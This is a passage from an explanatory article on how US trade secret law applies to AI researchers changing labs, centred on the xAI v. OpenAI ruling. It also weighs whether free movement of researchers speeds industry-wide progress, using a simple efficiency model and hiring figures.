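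- **Acquisition.** Even if Li had revealed secrets and OpenAI had known, xAI alleged only that OpenAI passively received them. Lin held that acquiring a secret under the Act requires active conduct.

Lin ruled on whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, not on what Li told OpenAI. Li denied wrongdoing, and the separate case against him was still active in June, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). A company that encouraged a recruit to reveal secrets, or knowingly used them, could still be liable.

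The next difficulty would have been proving use. Beck Reed Riden points out that even a model's developers can't fully explain how it works, so an outsider can hardly trace one of its abilities to a stolen method. Courts sometimes accept suspiciously fast progress as evidence. In an earlier self-driving car case, the court relied on an expert who thought a rival could not have independently developed what it demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left. That argument is weaker against a frontier lab, which regularly releases models with new abilities anyway.

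A federal appeals court has since made such cases harder to win. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the court ordered a new trial in a case between two technology companies because the jury instructions wrongly required the defendant to prove that the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully.

The law therefore protects labs much better against copied files than against remembered ideas. 华尔街见闻 calls job interviews the most common way technical details leak in China, where some candidates describe their team's methods to a competitor before they have a new job. Under Lin's reasoning, a US company that asks ordinary questions and only listens runs little legal risk, though the candidate may be breaking a contract.

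### Does free movement speed up progress?

When researchers change jobs, their new employers can use and build on methods that their old employers paid to develop. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston by letting knowledge spread between companies in this way. But a lab has less reason to fund research if it expects departing staff to take the results to other labs.

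Suppose five labs each find a different 1.2x improvement every year. If no researchers change labs, each lab's efficiency rises 1.2x a year. If researchers who change labs spread all five improvements, and the gains multiply, each lab's efficiency rises 2.5x. Even if the labs respond by searching less and find half as many improvements, efficiency still rises about 1.6x. Free movement would slow the labs down only if it led them to find over 80% fewer improvements.

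The result reverses if all five labs would have found the same improvement anyway. Researchers who change labs then spread nothing new, and any cut in the search for improvements slows every lab. Amodei's remark that labs tend to discover simple ideas independently suggests a good deal of overlap. Labs are less likely to develop the same complex systems, but one departing employee can take only part of such a system, so a rival may need to hire a whole group. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed model team within a year, according to ChinaTechNews, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

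There is little sign so far that the fear of losing discoveries has discouraged research. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their spending on compute several-fold even though their staff could leave for competitors at almost any time. Researchers' freedom to move between labs probably speeds up progress across the industry, although it hurts the labs whose discoveries they take with them.

Free movement of researchers does less to help labs with little compute catch up. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from rich labs to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but also in the other direction, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Free movement also gives researchers a larger share of what their methods are worth, because a lab that cannot forbid them to leave has to outbid the rivals who want them.
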